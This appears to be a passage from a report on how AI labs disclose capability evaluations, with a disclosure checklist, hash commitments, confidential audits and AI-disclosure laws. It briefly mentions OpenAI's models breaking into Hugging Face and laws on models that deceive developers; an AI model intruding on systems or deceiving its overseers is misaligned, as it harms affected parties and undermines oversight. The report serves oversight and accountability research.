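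2. The safeguards in place during the test. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on hacking challenges because it refused them all.
3. The scaffold, as code or as a full description that includes web access. The argument between Rohlf and Fang and colleagues was largely about whether GPT-4 could search for the answers.
4. The limits on tokens, turns, time and cost for each attempt. GPT-5.3 Codex had a hacking time horizon of 3.1 hours or 10.5 hours, depending on the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets instead of a single figure.
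5. The number of attempts and successes on each task. GPT-4's 87% allowed five attempts per flaw, and single attempts succeeded only 40% of the time.
6. Any hints or human help. Critics of AISLE's study objected mainly to how much it had told the models, and critics of Anthropic's espionage report wanted to know what the attackers had done themselves.
7. The false-positive rate. Schneier and Lie couldn't judge Mythos Preview's bug reports without knowing how often it flags sound code.
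8. The scoring rule, including the highest possible score. Ho and Berg couldn't interpret a biology threshold that seemed to require a score of 125%.
9. Comparison models, with a scaffold and budget as good as the main model's. Anthropic had put Opus 4.6's success at developing exploits close to zero, but Heelan got working exploits from an older model.
10. Sample tasks and full transcripts, chosen at random. Rodriguez and colleagues used participants' transcripts and notebooks to correct the usual explanation of why AI had helped novices so little in the laboratory.
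11. The result that would have changed the lab's conclusion, written down before the test. Anthropic's AI-research tests stopped counting as evidence of safety once its models did well on them, but the company reached the same conclusion on other grounds.

Items 4 and 5 also let an outsider estimate the cost of a rerun. With the facts on this list, an outsider can judge the published evidence, test a public model under the same conditions, or design an independent test that the lab can't dismiss as unfair. They would still need access to test a restricted model.

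The eleventh item matters most for a claim that a model *cannot* do something, because readers need to know what the lab would have counted as a warning.

### Three claims measured against the list

The table applies the list to the OpenBSD search that Carlini and colleagues described in April 2026, OpenAI's 2024 finding that GPT-4 gave people "at most a mild uplift" in planning a biological threat, and OpenAI's November 2026 figure for its research agents.

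| Item | Mythos Preview's OpenBSD search | GPT-4's "mild uplift" | Agents' 46% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Model name only | Partly: two versions described | No |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Yes: off for experts, on for students | Not stated |
| Scaffold | Partly: described, no code | Not needed: people used the model directly | No |
| Limits | Partly: total cost | Yes: up to five hours per session | Partly: median daily spending per researcher |
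| Attempts and successes | Partly: about 1,000 attempts, no success rate | Yes: 100 people, with counts of high scores | Partly: percentages, no counts |
| Hints and help | Yes: a different file for each attempt, then no help | Yes: everyone had the internet | Partly: "without help", not defined |
| False positives | No | Not applicable | No |
| Scoring rule | Partly: experts validated reports | Partly: marks out of 10, marking scheme private | No |
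| Comparison | Not for this search | Yes: an internet-only group | Yes: the agents of March |
| Samples and transcripts | Partly: the main bug, no transcript | No | No |
| Result that would change the conclusion | No | Partly: a statistical threshold | No |

OpenAI's claim, the oldest of the three, is the best disclosed. OpenAI ran a formal trial with a comparison group, and researchers usually report such trials in some detail. That is why Marcus could challenge OpenAI's reading of the numbers.

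The OpenBSD claim is better supported than its column suggests, because anyone can confirm the bug in the old source code. The missing items matter for other questions, such as how reliably the model finds bugs like this one and whether Opus 4.6 would have found it too. Anthropic could have supplied most of these items in half a page. Only the comparison with Opus 4.6 would have been expensive, since a similar search might have cost up to another $20,000.

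The list matters most for OpenAI's 46% figure, because outsiders have no bug or exploit to examine separately. Without a definition of success, even a reader who trusts OpenAI doesn't know what the agents did 46% of the time.

### Proving a date without publishing the document

Labs sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence secret for a while. A hash commitment lets a lab prove later that it already had a document on a certain date. Carlini and colleagues used this method for some of Mythos Preview's unpatched findings. It works as follows:

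1. The lab writes the document, such as a description of a flaw or a working attack on it.
2. It runs the document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The one Anthropic chose, SHA-3-224, produces 224 bits, or 56 letters and digits.
3. It publishes the code and keeps the document private.
4. Once the flaw has a fix, it publishes the document.
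5. Anyone can run the document through the same function and compare the codes. If the lab has altered even one letter, they won't match.

This is secure because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the document, and because it is practically impossible to find two documents with the same code. A dishonest lab might want such a pair so that it could later reveal whichever document suited it. Finding one would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, tries, which is about 165 million years at a billion billion tries per second.

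A short or predictable document is less safe, because outsiders can guess it. If a lab commits to a test score between 0.0% and 100.0%, there are only 1,001 possibilities, and anyone can compute all the codes and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string *r* to the document *d* and publish

*c* = H(*r*, *d*)

where H is the hash function. The lab reveals both *r* and *d* at the end.

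The code proves the date only if people can trust its publication date. Someone other than the lab should keep a dated copy, because a lab can edit its own post later. Anthropic edited its post two days after publication, although the only stated change was to the list of authors.

The code also doesn't prove that the document is true. A file that falsely describes a catastrophic flaw still has a valid code. Even if an exploit is real, that doesn't prove a model wrote it.

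A lab could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Carlini and colleagues reduced this risk by listing what kind of document each code stood for and promising to release every document within 135 days of reporting the flaw it concerned. For a flaw reported on April 7, 2026, the deadline would be August 20.

Hash commitments would be more useful if labs made them before a test. A lab could commit to its pass mark and method of analysis, then reveal them with the results, so that readers could check that it hadn't changed them after the test. *Evaluation Cards* mentions hashes of unpublished test plans as one possible safeguard.

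Commitments could also make spot checks of transcripts more reliable. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 attempts and publishes a code for each log. An outsider then picks 30 logs at random, and the lab has to show exactly those. If 10% of the logs contained a problem, such as an undisclosed hint, the chance that all 30 would be clean is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

The lab couldn't tidy up the chosen logs, because they would no longer match their codes. It could still have faked them before committing.

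### Confidential review and secure computing

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the lab show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Reed and colleagues gave labs credit for a missing detail if an outsider had vouched for it in this way.

How much a reviewer's statement is worth depends on how freely the reviewer could investigate and publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an outside investigation at OpenAI after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. A review on these terms can confirm or correct the company's account,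 but it probably won't find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But a month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the labs feared that evaluators working inside the company would take secrets to rivals, and that the talks covered having lab staff watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Labs could use both measures to protect their secrets without editing the findings.

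Readers can judge a confidential review better if the reviewer publishes the questions it set out to answer, what it asked for and didn't get, and whether its conclusions depend on redacted material. METR published the last of these in its review of Anthropic.

Remote testers also have to trust that the answers come from the model the lab names. Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could catch a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Detection depended mainly on access to the model's internal signals. The tests used small classifiers, which are far simpler than chatbots, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that an auditor who sees only a model's answers can't easily detect a dishonest lab.

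Secure computing could reduce how much a lab and an outside evaluator need to trust each other. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, and they can sign a statement of which program and files ran inside it. A lab could load its model there, and an evaluator could load secret test questions. Neither would see the other's material, and both would get the score and the signed statement. If the lab had already published a hash of the model's parameters, the statement would also show which checkpoint was tested.

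The two sides would still have to trust the processor's maker, and it would be hard to seal off a hacking test that involves a whole network of machines. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, uses mathematics instead of special hardware to prove the result of a calculation without revealing the inputs. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle when a single attempt can use 50 million tokens. Both methods would show that the lab ran the test it described, but not whether the test was a good one.

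### Objections to the list

Labs have good reason to withhold unpatched flaws, working exploits and dangerous biological details, which could help attackers, but most of the eleven items contain nothing like that. Knowing how many attempts a lab made, for example, helps an attacker very little. Even sample questions can be safe to publish. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposed that reports on biological question sets include one example, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. The scaffold is harder to disclose safely, because a good scaffold for hacking tests is also a good tool for hackers. A lab could publish a description of what the scaffold allows the model to do and show the code only to reviewers.

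Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because information that labs consider crucial can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, according to one of Reuters's sources. But labs would give away little about how to build a model by disclosing the number of attempts or a false-positive rate. They can sometimes also substitute one kind of access for another. When Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model treats two groups equally, extra data and computing power helped the auditor more than a deeper look inside the model did. They didn't test dangerous capabilities, so it isn't clear how well such substitutions would work there.

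Publishing test questions could spoil the test, because the next model might learn the answers in training. To limit this risk, SecureBio puts canary strings, unique pieces of text that make leaks easier to detect, into its tests. It also keeps the solutions to its private tests from the labs and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't train for particular tasks. A lab could still publish one or two sample questions and then retire them. Transcripts reveal more of the test, so labs may need to share them privately until they replace it.

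The list might also burden small labs, mainly because running comparison models and checking transcripts for dangerous material are expensive. A small lab could reasonably use one cheap comparison model and publish fewer transcripts. Most of the items are settings and counts that the testing software should already record, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. Leaving out the checkpoint or the number of attempts would be harder to justify, because they take almost no effort to report.

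### What the law requires labs to publish

No law in Europe or the United States requires labs to publish anything close to this list. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the AI Act. California and New York have passed laws with nearly identical publication requirements.

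| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Companies that sign | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same |
| The public gets | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same |
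| Officials also get | A full report on each model | Summaries of risks from the lab's internal use of its models | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Varies with severity | 15 days | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the most useful information goes to the European AI Office. Companies must submit a Safety and Security Model Report there (ALLAI, 2025). The Code also requires an outside evaluation, but companies can skip it if the model is as safe as one already assessed or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

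California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish its summaries by the day it releases a model, and it can do so in a system card. The law doesn't mention token limits, numbers of attempts or scaffolds, so a lab could comply with a few paragraphs. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

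A lab can remove trade secrets and security details from its summaries, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It also has to keep the full version for five years. These rules could help in a later dispute, but they cover only what the lab cut from its published documents, so they don't require a lab to keep test logs that it never put in a document.

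SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lab might break this rule by presenting its best result from many attempts as typical, but the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. An outsider would need the lab's records to tell whether such a statement was exempt.

Incident reporting also has gaps. Goyal and colleagues say that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't trigger California's reporting duty, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the category for models that deceive their developer excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke.

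New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rules on summaries, redactions and false statements. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so a researcher who shows that a lab's claim is misleading has to persuade the attorney general to act. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

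The thresholds in both laws exempt small companies, but a cheaply trained model can also be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged this in the bill and said that further legislation might be needed for smaller developers. For now, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the rules on new models, however capable it is.

The White House has a voluntary AI security framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organizations were urging the White House to publish it. Goyal and colleagues report that members of Congress have proposed mandatory audits for frontier labs.
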